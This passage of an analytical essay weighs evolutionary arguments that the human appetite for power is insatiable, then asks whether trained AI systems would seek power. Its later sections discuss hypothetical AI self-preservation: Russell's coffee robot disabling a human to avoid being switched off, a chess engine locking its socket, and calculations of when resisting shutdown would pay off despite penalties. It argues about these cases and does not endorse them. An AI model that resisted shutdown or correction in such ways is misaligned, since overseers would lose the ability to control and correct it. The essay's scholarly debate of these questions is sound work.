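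Watson could reply that rank is relative. If only the top few animals breed, how much strength or territory an animal needs depends on how much its rivals have, and each one's gains push the others to seek more. This is a better argument than the one from relative fitness alone, and it could explain why contests escalate. But the escalation has a limit, because a type that loses more fitness by competing than it gains by winning will leave fewer offspring than a type that gives up.

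Biologists often model such contests with the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its fitness by 10. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each loses 3 on average. When two doves meet, each is equally likely to get the prize, so each gains 2 on average.

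| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −3 | 4 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 2 |

If a fraction h of the population are hawks, a hawk can expect −3h + 4(1 − h), or 4 − 7h, from its next contest, and a dove can expect 2(1 − h). When 10 per cent are hawks, a hawk can expect 3.3 and a dove 1.8, so hawks spread. When 70 per cent are hawks, a hawk can expect −0.9 and a dove 0.6, so hawks decline. The two payoffs are equal when h is 0.4, so the population settles at 40 per cent hawks. This stable share equals the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury. If the prize were worth 8, the share would be 80 per cent, and if it were worth more than 10, every animal would fight.

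At the stable point, hawks and doves can both expect 1.2 from a contest. In a population of only doves, each could expect 2, but a hawk would do better there, so hawks would spread. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with recognising that selection can reduce average fitness when a type's success depends on how common it is. This gives some support to Watson's gloomy view of competition. But even though fitness is relative throughout the game and every animal could use the prize, most of them won't fight for it.

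The 40 per cent could consist of animals that always fight, or every animal could fight in 40 per cent of its contests. The doves also want the prize, since they take it when nobody attacks them. The game therefore shows that selection can limit how much animals will risk for power, but it doesn't show that any of them would stop wanting more.

### Why thirst has a limit

Relative fitness applies to every trait, not just those related to power. An animal that drinks too little will leave fewer offspring than its rivals, but selection hasn't produced an insatiable thirst, because an animal that never stopped drinking would waste time and might die. If relative fitness alone implied an insatiable appetite for anything that helps reproduction, it would imply one for water too.

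A defender of the argument therefore has to explain what makes power special. One plausible answer is that people can store power and exchange it for many other things, whereas an animal can use only so much water. But this answer, like the convergence argument, relies on power being useful, and additional power can stop being useful.

Extra food, for example, may add little to the reproductive success of an animal that already has plenty. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) uses an S-shaped curve to relate an animal's energy reserves to its reproductive success. Reserves run from 0 to 1, and success can approach 4. An extra 0.1 of reserves adds about 0.17 to the success of a starving animal, 0.49 to that of one just below the halfway point, and 0.17 to that of one that is nearly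 full. Haaland and colleagues expect this pattern wherever an animal needs a certain amount of resources to complete a task, such as surviving a cold night or reaching a certain social rank. If power over a band of hunter-gatherers worked in the same way, a leader who could already feed and protect a large family would gain little from more power.

Even if extra power had always led to more offspring, it wouldn't follow that people want power. Selection works through proximate drives, the motives an animal feels, and drives for other things can also lead to power. Someone who enjoys company and takes pride in good work may end up with influential friends without ever wanting influence.

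Watson counts motives like these as ways of pursuing power. When a critic accused him of confusing power with competence, he answered that people may sincerely strive for competence and prestige, but that human minds evolved to do so because both lead to power. He also says that power serves inclusive fitness, which counts the reproduction of relatives as well as one's own, so by his own reasoning power is a means too. Power isn't the single fundamental value in either of two senses of "fundamental". If fundamental values are what a person wants for its own sake, there seem to be many. If they are whatever explains why those wants evolved, reproduction is the only one.

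Watson challenges readers to name a different human value, and says that all of them translate into the pursuit of power. But if generosity and ruthlessness both count as pursuing power, nothing people do could be evidence against the claim. The evolutionary literature doesn't offer an agreed narrower definition either. Valković (2026), in *Power and cultural evolution*, finds that power is almost absent from theories of how culture evolves. These theories use the related concepts of dominance and prestige, but she argues that neither can replace a concept of power. If she is right, evidence that people want prestige doesn't show that they want power.

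Watson also says that people are always looking for opportunities to gain more power, however much they have, often without being aware of it. This may well be true, but people can notice an opportunity without wanting it enough to accept the drawbacks, just as many people look at advertisements for houses in their street with no intention of moving.

### Satisfaction that doesn't last

Rayo and Becker (2007) make a more careful evolutionary argument that success never satisfies people for long. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, they treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options and ask what kind evolution would favour.

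The instrument has two limitations. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because a finite brain can produce only so much pleasure or pain. People also can't distinguish two options if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and a forager notices only differences of at least 0.05. If her happiness rises steadily as her harvest goes from 0 to 100 baskets of fruit, a plan that yields 12 baskets will feel the same as one that yields 15, because the difference in happiness is only 0.03. If it instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 between 10 and 20 baskets, the difference is 0.3 and she can easily choose. But that scale would be useless in a richer forest where every plan yielded more than 20 baskets, so it needs to move with her opportunities.

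In Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft, the best happiness scale has a single step when errors of perception are very small. The forager is happy if she gathers at least as much as she could expect from choosing well, and unhappy otherwise. Her past results help set this benchmark. In the simplest version, where good or bad luck persists from one season to the next, the benchmark is last season's harvest. Her expected happiness is then the same whether she has been doing well or badly for years, because only the latest surprise affects it.

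Other people's results are informative too. If everyone's harvest depends on the weather, a poor harvest in a year when others did well suggests a bad choice. In one version of the model, the forager's benchmark is her own last harvest plus the change in her peers' average. Suppose she gathered 10 baskets last season while her peers averaged 12, and they now average 15. She needs at least 13 to be happy, so 12 will disappoint her even though it is more than she had before. If her peers stay at 15, her benchmark for the following season will be 12, so she will have become used to having less than they do.

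This is good reason to doubt that any fixed amount of success would keep people satisfied. It also resembles Hobbes's remark that happiness is a continual progress of desire from one object to another. But the model doesn't single out power. The forager's harvest stands for whatever tangible goals favoured reproduction among our ancestors, and Rayo and Becker's examples are wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and family. They also assume, rather than derive, that more is better. If holding a larger territory cost a family more children than it fed, the family would have no reason under the model to want the territory.

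The comparisons with peers don't come from relative fitness, either. Rayo and Becker note that such comparisons would follow immediately if evolution directly rewarded doing better than others, but show that they can arise even if only absolute success matters, because other people's results help to separate good choices from good luck. Evidence that people envy their neighbours therefore doesn't show that Watson's explanation is correct.

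"Never enough" can mean that satisfaction doesn't last, or that a person always tries to get more. The model directly supports the first meaning. A deposed chief's benchmark will fall, and he will get used to his new position just as he got used to the old one. He will still choose whatever he expects to bring the best results, which might be spending time with his grandchildren rather than trying to become chief again.

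### Do long shots at power pay?

Watson also claims that humans evolved to take big risks for power. The few who succeeded, even briefly, could have had so many children that people who took the risk had more children on average than those who didn't. He thinks this explains why people are trying to build general AI when they could build safer, specialised systems.

Biologists call an option risky if its payoff varies. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history, and population size* gives the example of Martu women in Australia, who can hunt large but hard-to-catch kangaroos or small but common goanna lizards. If both kinds of hunting led to the same number of children on average, selection would tend to favour hunting lizards. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* finds that among strategies with the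 same average fertility, the one with the lowest variance has the highest fitness. In *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility*, Orr (2007) compares this effect with investors' aversion to risk.

Watson is talking about risks that do better on average, though, and selection may favour those. Whether it does depends largely on whether the people who take them succeed and fail independently. In one of Haaland and colleagues' models, a safe option always gives a fitness of 1.8, while a gamble gives 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, for an average of 2. If each gambler's luck is independent, a large group of gamblers will average close to 2 in every generation and outgrow the cautious type. If they all win or lose together, one good generation and one bad one will multiply their numbers by 3.8 × 0.2, or 0.76. Over the same two generations, the cautious type would multiply by 1.8 × 1.8,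 or 3.24, if nothing else limited its growth.

Haaland and colleagues simulated this choice in populations of 5,000 over 2,000 seasons. Gambling took over when luck was independent or nearly so, even if each animal made only one decision before breeding and about half the population therefore had hardly any offspring. When each animal made one decision and they all shared the same luck, the safe option won. With ten decisions, an animal's good and bad luck tended to even out before it bred, and nearly all the animals gambled however much luck they shared. Multiplying payoffs across generations explains most of this pattern, although *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* cautions that this calculation alone can't always predict when playing safe is the better strategy.

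Watson's claim is most plausible when bids are independent. A man who fails to become chief of one village doesn't spoil his cousin's chances in another. But power is scarce, so a bid becomes less likely to succeed as more people make one. In a simple example, there are many villages of 100 people, each with a single chief who leaves 30 offspring. Failed bidders leave none, and people who don't compete leave 2. With 10 bidders in each village, a bidder can expect 3 offspring, so the tendency to bid will spread. With 20 bidders, the figure is 1.5, and the tendency will decline. The number of bidders settles at 15, where a bidder can also expect 2 offspring. Selection does preserve some recklessness in these villages, but 85 of every 100 people don't compete.

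The value of a gamble also depends on how much the gambler already has. On Haaland and colleagues' curve for energy reserves, an even chance of gaining or losing 0.1 raises the expected success of an animal with reserves of 0.2 by about 6 per cent, but lowers that of an animal with reserves of 0.8 by about 1 per cent. If power works like food, selection would favour risky gambles by people with little power and caution by people with a lot. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the powerful need more power as much as everyone else does.

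Watson has a better argument when a gamble can harm everyone equally, rather than only the gamblers. Such harm reduces the gamblers' fitness and the average fitness in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the gamblers' share of the population. Suppose that the type with 2.2 offspring gets its extra 0.2 from a practice that has a 1 per cent chance in each generation of killing the entire population. In every generation that survives, the type still gains on its rivals as before, but only about 37 per cent of such populations would last 100 generations. Competition within a population therefore doesn't protect it against dangers that all its members share equally.

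People may also misjudge which kind of risk they face. *To maximize or randomize?* suggests that the risks our ancestors faced may have shaped our attitudes to risk, and that we may not be able to tell shared risks from independent ones in daily life. A taste for long shots that evolved when only the gambler stood to lose could lead people to gamble with everyone's lives. But caution that evolved under shared risks could just as easily make people too timid when the risks are independent. Which mistake is more likely depends on what bids for power were like in the past, and Watson offers no evidence about this.

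His account of AI research also can't explain why some researchers chose general AI and others didn't. He holds up AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, as the kind of specialised AI that people should build. But if every normal human being pursues power above all, the people who built AlphaFold had the same motive as the researchers who chose general AI.

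## Is the human appetite for power really never satisfied?

Watson's argument holds only if power brought our ancestors more children and they evolved a desire for power that doesn't weaken however much power they gain. Researchers have gathered evidence on both points, although most have studied status, which overlaps with power but isn't the same thing.

### Did status bring men more children?

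In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, the anthropologists Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. They left out industrial societies because contraception and modern medicine could hide the effects of status. The studies measured a man's status by his strength or size, his hunting, his wealth or his political influence. They measured his reproductive success by his surviving children, or by something that contributes to it, such as how many wives he had.

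Men's status and reproductive success had a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this figure shows that status accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in men's reproductive success. If both followed bell curves, about 56 per cent of men with above-average status would also have above-average reproductive success, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For males of other primate species, von Rueden and Jaeggi report 0.80 on a stretched scale used for combining studies. This corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, which would raise the 56 per cent to 73. The comparison is rough, because the primate data covered only mating success.

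The four kinds of status had almost identical effects. How people got their food also made little difference. The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools, 0.18 for farmers who use ploughs and animals, and 0.29 for herders, though the last figure is based on only 15 results. Whether some men in the society had several wives mattered more, as did which aspect of reproductive success the researchers had measured.

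| Effect of men's status on | Where some men have several wives | Where marriage is monogamous |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wives, affairs or early marriage | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Fewer deaths among children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Even a weak association can matter in evolution if it lasts, because small differences in fertility compound over generations. But selection favours a desire for status only if the desire is heritable and affects reproduction. Suppose that men who want status more also tend to get it, with a correlation of 0.3, and that the desire affects their number of children in no other way. The correlation between the desire and the number of children would then be only about 0.06 (0.3 × 0.19). Status may also not be the reason these men have more children. A healthy man may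 find it easier both to win respect and to raise children, and a man with several grown sons has allies in the village who can help him gain status.

Watson's argument depends especially on what happens at the top of the status ladder, and we can't learn much about that from a correlation. The correlation could be the same whether each step up in status brought equally many extra children or most of the gain came from escaping the bottom. Some rulers clearly had a great many descendants. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite genetic studies that trace common Y chromosomes to men such as Genghis Khan. But they point out that where children's prospects depend on inherited wealth, parents who invest in status have reason to have fewer children. They suggest that only people at the very top may escape this trade-off.

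We know much less about women. Von Rueden and Jaeggi analysed only men and left open how women's status works. *Sex-Biased Parental Investment among Contemporary Chinese Peasants* reports strong evidence from traditional societies that status affects men's reproductive success more than women's. One reason is that a man can have children with many women, so the number of children can vary more among men. How much more depends on marriage customs. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* finds that the number of children varied significantly more among men than women for the Dogon of Mali, where many men have several wives, but not for the monogamous Pitcairn Islanders. Women may still compete for status for other reasons. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a review of research among a people of Amazonian Bolivia, describes women's competition there as less overt than men's but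 equally important.

### Respect and fear

Anthropologists distinguish status based on dominance, where others defer to someone because he can harm them, from status based on prestige, where they defer freely because he has skills or knowledge they value, as a good hunter does. The two are often hard to separate, since people may admire a fighter who protects them.

Tsimane men who could win fights had more children within marriage than other men of their age. Prestigious men did too, and fewer of their children died. Prestigious men also married women who started having children younger, which seems to have been the most important link between status and reproductive success. UC Santa Barbara, in its account of this research, also stresses that high-status men could call on allies in conflicts or for help producing food.

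Dominance and prestige both count as power in the broad sense, because villagers may do what an elder suggests whether they fear or respect him. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines power more narrowly, as influence that comes from controlling resources or being able to punish, and distinguishes it from status, which consists of respect, admiration and voluntary deference. A supervisor who got the job through a relative may have power without status.

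Watson sees competence and prestige as routes to power, which he defines as access to resources and security. If we hold him to that definition, evidence could count against his view. The Tsimane don't give high-status men more food than their peers, so prestige adds less to a man's resources there than we might have guessed, although having allies presumably makes him safer. If prestigious men gained neither resources nor security and still had more children, perhaps because they married more fertile women, Watson would be wrong about why men evolved to want prestige. He could count a fertile wife as a resource, but then he would be saying only that people evolved to seek whatever helped them reproduce.

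It would be easier to test what people want now. Researchers could offer people the chance to become very good at something in private, with no money, influence or admiration to gain from it. People who kept practising would seem to want competence for its own sake, whatever the evolutionary origin of that desire. Many people already do something like this when they play the piano alone at home.

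### Influence over others or freedom from them

A powerful position can offer both influence over other people and autonomy, meaning freedom from their influence. In nine studies from Europe, the United States and India, reported in 2016, Lammers and colleagues tested whether people want power for the influence or for the autonomy. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, but experiencing it as influence didn't predict how much they wanted it. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

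A junior lawyer might want to become a partner because the partners keep making her work in the evenings. If the firm lets her choose her own hours, she may lose interest in promotion. But she will have as much reason to want it as before if the firm instead gives her three assistants to supervise, because her evenings will be no freer.

These results are hard to reconcile with Watson's claim. If autonomy counts as power, people in these studies gained some power and then wanted it less. If autonomy doesn't count, they had wanted something other than power. Watson could reply that the effect might not last, and Rayo and Becker's model gives this some support, because it implies that people get used to whatever they gain. But he would then need evidence that people who have long had autonomy go back to wanting power as much as they did before.

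The difference between influence and autonomy may also explain why some powerful people never seem to have enough power. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (2017) combined new data (n = 298) with existing data (n = 498) and found that having a lot of influence over others was not associated with having a lot of autonomy. Someone who seeks high office for autonomy may therefore gain influence but little freedom, and keep seeking higher positions in the hope of finding it. This would look like an insatiable appetite for power, even though a less powerful job with more freedom might have satisfied them.

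People do seem to value some control for its own sake. Economists have found that people often prefer to make a decision themselves even when this doesn't raise their payoff. This could again reflect a taste for autonomy, or people may overestimate how much their own choices can achieve.

### Does having status make people want more of it?

Anderson and colleagues reviewed a large literature to find out whether the desire for status is a fundamental motive. They call a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects people's long-term well-being, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it doesn't derive from another motive, and people have it regardless of culture, age, sex and personality. People can have several such motives, so calling one fundamental doesn't mean that everything else they want is a means to it. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria.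 For example, one set of studies followed business students into their first jobs and found that their happiness rose and fell with their standing among the people around them.

The same review describes experiments that suggest people's desire for status grows as they gain it. Blader and Chen told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants then cared more than others did about whether their opponent showed them respect. Willer had people play games in which they could contribute to a group fund, then told some of them that the group found them highly prestigious. Those players gave more in the next round, while players told they had only moderate prestige gave less. *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps, 2020) argues for the general conclusion stated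 in its title.

This is the best psychological evidence for something like Watson's claim, but it may only show that people with high status want to keep it, rather than gain more. Anderson and colleagues report that people will pay more and work harder to avoid losing status than to gain it. Hobbes would have recognised this pattern, and it suggests that people with secure positions might worry about status less. People with low status still seem to care about it. *Is Deference the Price of Being Reasonable?* (2017) cites research in which low-status group members valued the respect of others as much as everyone else did.

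People may also want more status than others, however much they have. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) gave 226 students invented ratings of their status in a group of five. Each student was rated either 4 or 6 out of 7, and was told that the rest of the group averaged either 4 or 6. Students rated 6 felt better when the others averaged 4 than when the others also averaged 6, although the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Students felt no better when everyone had 6 than when everyone had 4. Anderson and Hildreth take this to refute the idea that people care about their absolute level of status. That goes too far, because a comparison of 113 students could easily miss a modest effect.

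They also asked 715 Americans to choose between two imaginary groups. In one version, your status would be 5 in a group where everyone else averaged 6, or 4.5 in a group where everyone else averaged 4. To measure how much weight a person gives to relative status, they use the formula

weight = ln(own status in second group ÷ own status in first) ÷ ln(others' status in second group ÷ others' status in first)

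for someone who finds the two groups equally attractive. A weight of 0 means that only absolute status matters to the person, and a weight of 1 means that only relative status does. Here the weight is ln(4.5/5) ÷ ln(4/6), or about 0.26, so anyone who picks the second group gives relative status at least that much weight. Respondents preferred to have higher status than others, even at the cost of a lower absolute level for everyone.

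A desire like this resembles relative fitness in that one person's gain is another's loss, so some people in any group are bound to be dissatisfied. But whoever is at the top has what they wanted, so the desire needn't be insatiable. What people think they are competing for also matters. *The Full Spectrum of Status Striving Motivation*, a dissertation, points out that people can treat a conflict over status as a fight for rank, which only one side can win, or as a negotiation over respect, which both can have.

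People also differ in how much more status they want. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their status as high tended to have better psychological health, while people who aspired to higher status tended to have worse. Each association remained after they controlled for the other. This doesn't show whether wanting more status harms psychological health or results from poor health. Still, many people evidently see themselves as well respected without wanting much more.

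### Foragers who restrain their leaders

Humans lived by foraging for most of their history. In many recent nomadic foraging groups, adults (or at least the men) made decisions by consensus, and leaders emerged only occasionally and gained little from leading. In *Status drives men's reproductive success across non-industrial world* (2016), Jaeggi notes that the !Kung of the Kalahari do not allow hunters to brag about their kills. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's *Hierarchy in the Forest* for the observation that people often join forces against anyone who tries to coerce them.

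The !Kung would hardly need a rule against bragging if nobody wanted to brag, so these customs are some evidence that the desire for status is widespread. But the people who enforce the rule seem to care at least as much about not having a master as about status. They may be protecting their own power, as Watson could say, but only an equal share of it. We can't tell whether they would take more if they safely could, just as we couldn't tell whether the doves in the hawk-dove game had stopped wanting the prize.

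Other evidence suggests that foragers were less equal than this picture implies. Some groups on the west coast of North America recognised chiefs, and in some Australian groups old men held authority and many men had several wives. Modern foragers may also be unusually egalitarian because stronger neighbours have pushed them onto poor land, although anthropologists dispute this. Political equality also doesn't imply reproductive equality. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that status affected reproductive success about as much among foragers as among farmers. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* similarly finds, across 90 human populations, that inequality in the number of children hardly varies with how people get their food.

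Foragers without wealth can still compete for prestige. *Polygyny without wealth* studied the BaYaka of Central Africa, who accumulate no property, and found that men who were popular recipients in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives. This supports the claim that selection favoured a desire for standing among one's companions, but gives little reason to think it favoured a desire to rule them.

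### Rich men and small families

If people wanted reproductive success itself, rich men in industrial countries would have far more children than they do. Billionaires could each afford to raise several hundred, but hardly any try. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that richer men in these countries have slightly more children than poorer men, but this is largely because poorer men are more likely to have none.

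The usual explanation is that selection gave people desires for things that used to lead to children, such as sex and status, and that these desires persist even though the link has weakened. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* makes this point about contraception, which lets people have sex without having children. For the same reason, researchers studying industrial populations often count sexual partners instead of offspring.

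Watson's statement that there is never enough fitness is therefore about selection, and we can infer little from it about what would satisfy a person. Someone can feel that two children are plenty even though selection would always favour a type that left more. If people can be satisfied with far fewer children than they could raise, they might also be satisfied with a modest amount of power.

The same evidence weakens an objection to Watson. Power stops helping people reproduce at some point, but their desire for it need not stop there, because the desire doesn't depend on whether they are still gaining children. A politician who doesn't want a family can be as ambitious as a sultan. Low fertility is therefore compatible with an insatiable appetite for power, and we need direct evidence about the appetite to tell whether people have one.

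### How strong is the motive?

That evidence supports the claim that a desire for status is common. *Status effects on men's reproductive success* (2016), Smith's commentary on von Rueden and Jaeggi's work, describes attempts to gain or keep status as ubiquitous in human groups and especially evident among men.

The desire for respect may also be universal. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which people who felt respected were happier in every region. This shows that respect is good for people almost everywhere, though not quite that everyone pursues it. Psychologists treat the desire for power in the narrower sense, however, mainly as something that varies between people, and some people actively avoid power. Anderson and colleagues find this puzzling, since power brings many of the same benefits as status. They suggest that society may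 approve more of wanting admiration than of wanting to force others to do things. If so, some people may want more power than they admit, as Watson believes, but only their behavior when they can take power unobserved would show this.

There is less reason to think that the desire for status or power dominates other motives. In the same survey, respect predicted people's long-term feelings better than the other needs measured. But the desire to belong matters separately, and Anderson and colleagues explicitly decline to rank status above it. People's priorities also change with their circumstances. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite a study of Hadza foragers in which men with a newborn in camp brought back more of the foods that are shared less widely. A man who cared above all about his reputation would presumably have kept hunting for food he could give to everyone. A new father might, however,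 expect status to matter again later, when his children need allies.

The studies by Lammers and colleagues are evidence against insatiability as a general human trait, because autonomy reduced the desire for power. The experiments on status point the other way, but they measured how people reacted over minutes or hours to being told that they were respected. A better test would follow people for years as they gained power and security, and repeatedly offer them more power in exchange for increasing sacrifices of time, money and friendships. People with an insatiable appetite would be willing to sacrifice nearly as much each time. Most people probably wouldn't, judging by how many turn down promotions or retire from jobs they could have kept, but a few might, and they would be more likely than the rest to end up in charge.

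## Are trained AI systems like evolved animals in the relevant way?

Even if every human had an insatiable desire for power, AI systems might not share it, because they have no ancestors who competed to leave offspring. Some sceptics about AI takeover base their argument on this difference. Other writers treat evolution as a warning, since selection for fitness produced minds that want things other than fitness, and training might similarly produce AI systems that want things other than what they were trained to pursue.

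### Horns, elephants and conquistadors

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. By this definition, intelligence doesn't supply the goal. They think people associate intelligence with dominance because clever primates rose in rank and left more offspring, but intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Natural selection also gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect them to lack this instinct and to serve whatever goals people set.

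Much of this is the orthogonality thesis, from which Bostrom concludes that we can't rely on a superintelligent system to be harmless. Zador and LeCun reach a more comforting conclusion because they assume that people will choose the system's goal and that a harmless goal will lead to harmless behaviour.

Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun infer that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The elephants are also a problem for Watson's argument, because selection for relative fitness shaped both sexes, yet dominance matters far more to the males. The drive for dominance seems to depend on whether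 winning fights leads to more offspring, and the relative nature of fitness doesn't determine that.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress. Pinker says that no law turns intelligent agents into ruthless conquistadors, and that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. Boudry thinks people who fear AI domination are projecting their own taste for power onto machines. But he adds in a footnote that women still want to survive and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. This is a large concession, because survival and unchanged goals are the first two items on Bostrom's list. A mind with no interest in conquest could still resist being switched off or retrained.

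In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that evolved aliens would probably be selfish and hungry for power, since natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and altruism evolves only under specific conditions. But these sceptics argue that natural selection, which gave animals their drive to dominate, did not produce AI systems, so AI systems will lack that drive unless someone builds it in or breeds them in a similar way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition with it, but it doesn't rule out AI systems seeking power for reasons other than an evolved drive.

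### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell describes a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even though nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

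If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 2 per cent chance that the human will switch off the robot first, leaving the human alone is worth 0.98 and pressing the button is worth 1. Pressing the button is better whenever that chance is above zero.

LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an objective like this without safeguards. If the designers subtract 0.05 for switching off a human, pressing the button that does so is worth only 0.95, and the robot leaves the human alone. Zador asked why pressing the button would be the best policy, since humans might retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot 5 per cent of the time, pressing is also worth 0.95. Zador compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural solution.

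Russell complained, correctly, that they were changing his example. Their replies are still fair if the question is what real machines would do, but each one blocks only one action. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that he wants to avoid that too. The force field harms nobody, so it would escape a penalty for harming humans and be worth the full 1 in the numerical example. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many such caveats for designers to add each one explicitly.

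LeCun also pointed out that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is largely right for a task with a clear end. He expected people to correct bad objectives as problems appeared, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both have a point, but Facebook's objective was easy to correct because its software wasn't making plans that the change would disrupt.

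LeCun claims that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. He asked why, if they were strong, non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others. But the convergence argument gives no reason to expect them to, because an animal that lives and feeds alone would gain little from obedient neighbours. Elsewhere in the exchange, LeCun himself relies on strong instrumental goals when he says that laws deter theft because people want to avoid punishment. Similarly, many people get up early for forty years mainly to earn a salary. An instrumental goal can be as strong as the goal it serves, though it should vanish when it stops being useful.

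The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the main disagreement was over whether people could fix the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of success might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. Alex Turner, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, says the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it. This seems right, because Russell's robot shows that a machine can have a reason to seek power without an evolved drive, but a single example can't show how many real machines would have such a reason.

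### Two meanings of "goal"

Boudry answers Russell differently in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), arguing that we use the word "goal" for two very different things. An evolved creature's goals are lasting drives that it takes into every situation, along with a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive, whereas a computer program's goals are narrow targets that apply in one setting and involve no self. He thinks people attribute a narrow target to a machine and then expect the machine to behave as if it had a lasting drive.

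His clearest example, in the Human Progress essay, is a chess program. We may say it wants to win, but it won't resist if someone unplugs it just before it delivers checkmate.

Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged, but an ordinary chess engine would not, because it considers only positions on the board. It has no representation of a plug and no move that could protect one. Suppose we gave it both. It can force checkmate in three moves, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will unplug it first, and it can spend one turn locking the socket and still force the win. If it ranks plans by the probability of checkmate, locking the socket scores 1 and playing on scores 0.9, so it will lock the socket, even though its goal ends with the game and it has no sense of self.

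The convergence argument therefore doesn't need goals of Boudry's first kind, but it does need a system that predicts the effects of its actions in the world and treats an interruption as a failure. Boudry is right that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee either of these. He is also right that it matters how long a goal lasts, since an engine whose goal covers only one game has no reason to keep itself plugged in after that game ends.

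He also argues that deception, in the biological sense, has to serve an interest. A moth doesn't intend to deceive with the misleading patterns on its wings, but the patterns help its genes spread. A language model that misleads someone gains nothing in this way, because its success doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be. That may be a good reason not to call the model selfish, but a system can harm people without gaining anything of this kind, as the model does when it misleads someone and the coffee robot does when it disables its owner.

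Boudry recommends that designers make goals conditional and temporary, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. He suggests they might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. This rule may deter resistance less than he hopes. Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 for finishing a job and 0 if it lets someone shut it down halfway. Resisting earns 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does, so the system has nothing to lose by trying. The rule would work better if complying also earned a reward. If that reward were 0.9, resisting would have the higher expected reward only when the chance of getting caught was below 10 per cent.

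Boudry says that current language models do nothing until someone asks them something. One of his readers objected that agents built from these models now pursue goals for longer and longer periods. LeCun similarly said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was a reasonable description then, but it is less so now that software can keep prompting a model for hours after a person's last instruction. Boudry also replies, following Eric Drexler, that many systems are loose collections of models that developers start up for brief tasks, with no lasting entity coordinating them. Lasting goals may be rare if developers keep building systems this way, but that will depend on what customers want agents to do.

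Boudry's advice has a more basic problem. He writes about the goals that "we encode" in AI systems, but developers don't write goals directly into a trained system. They choose how to score its behaviour, and training produces a system that scores well. That system may score well while pursuing a different goal from the one its developers intended.

### Evolution as a precedent

This possibility is the main subject of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what people optimise a system to do from what the system itself pursues. They define an optimiser as something that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well by an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't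 search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser.

Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for settings of a network that score well. If planning helps with the task, the network it finds may be an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Its objective may differ from the training objective, since the two only have to agree on the training examples. When they favour different actions in a new situation, the result is goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that collected keys.

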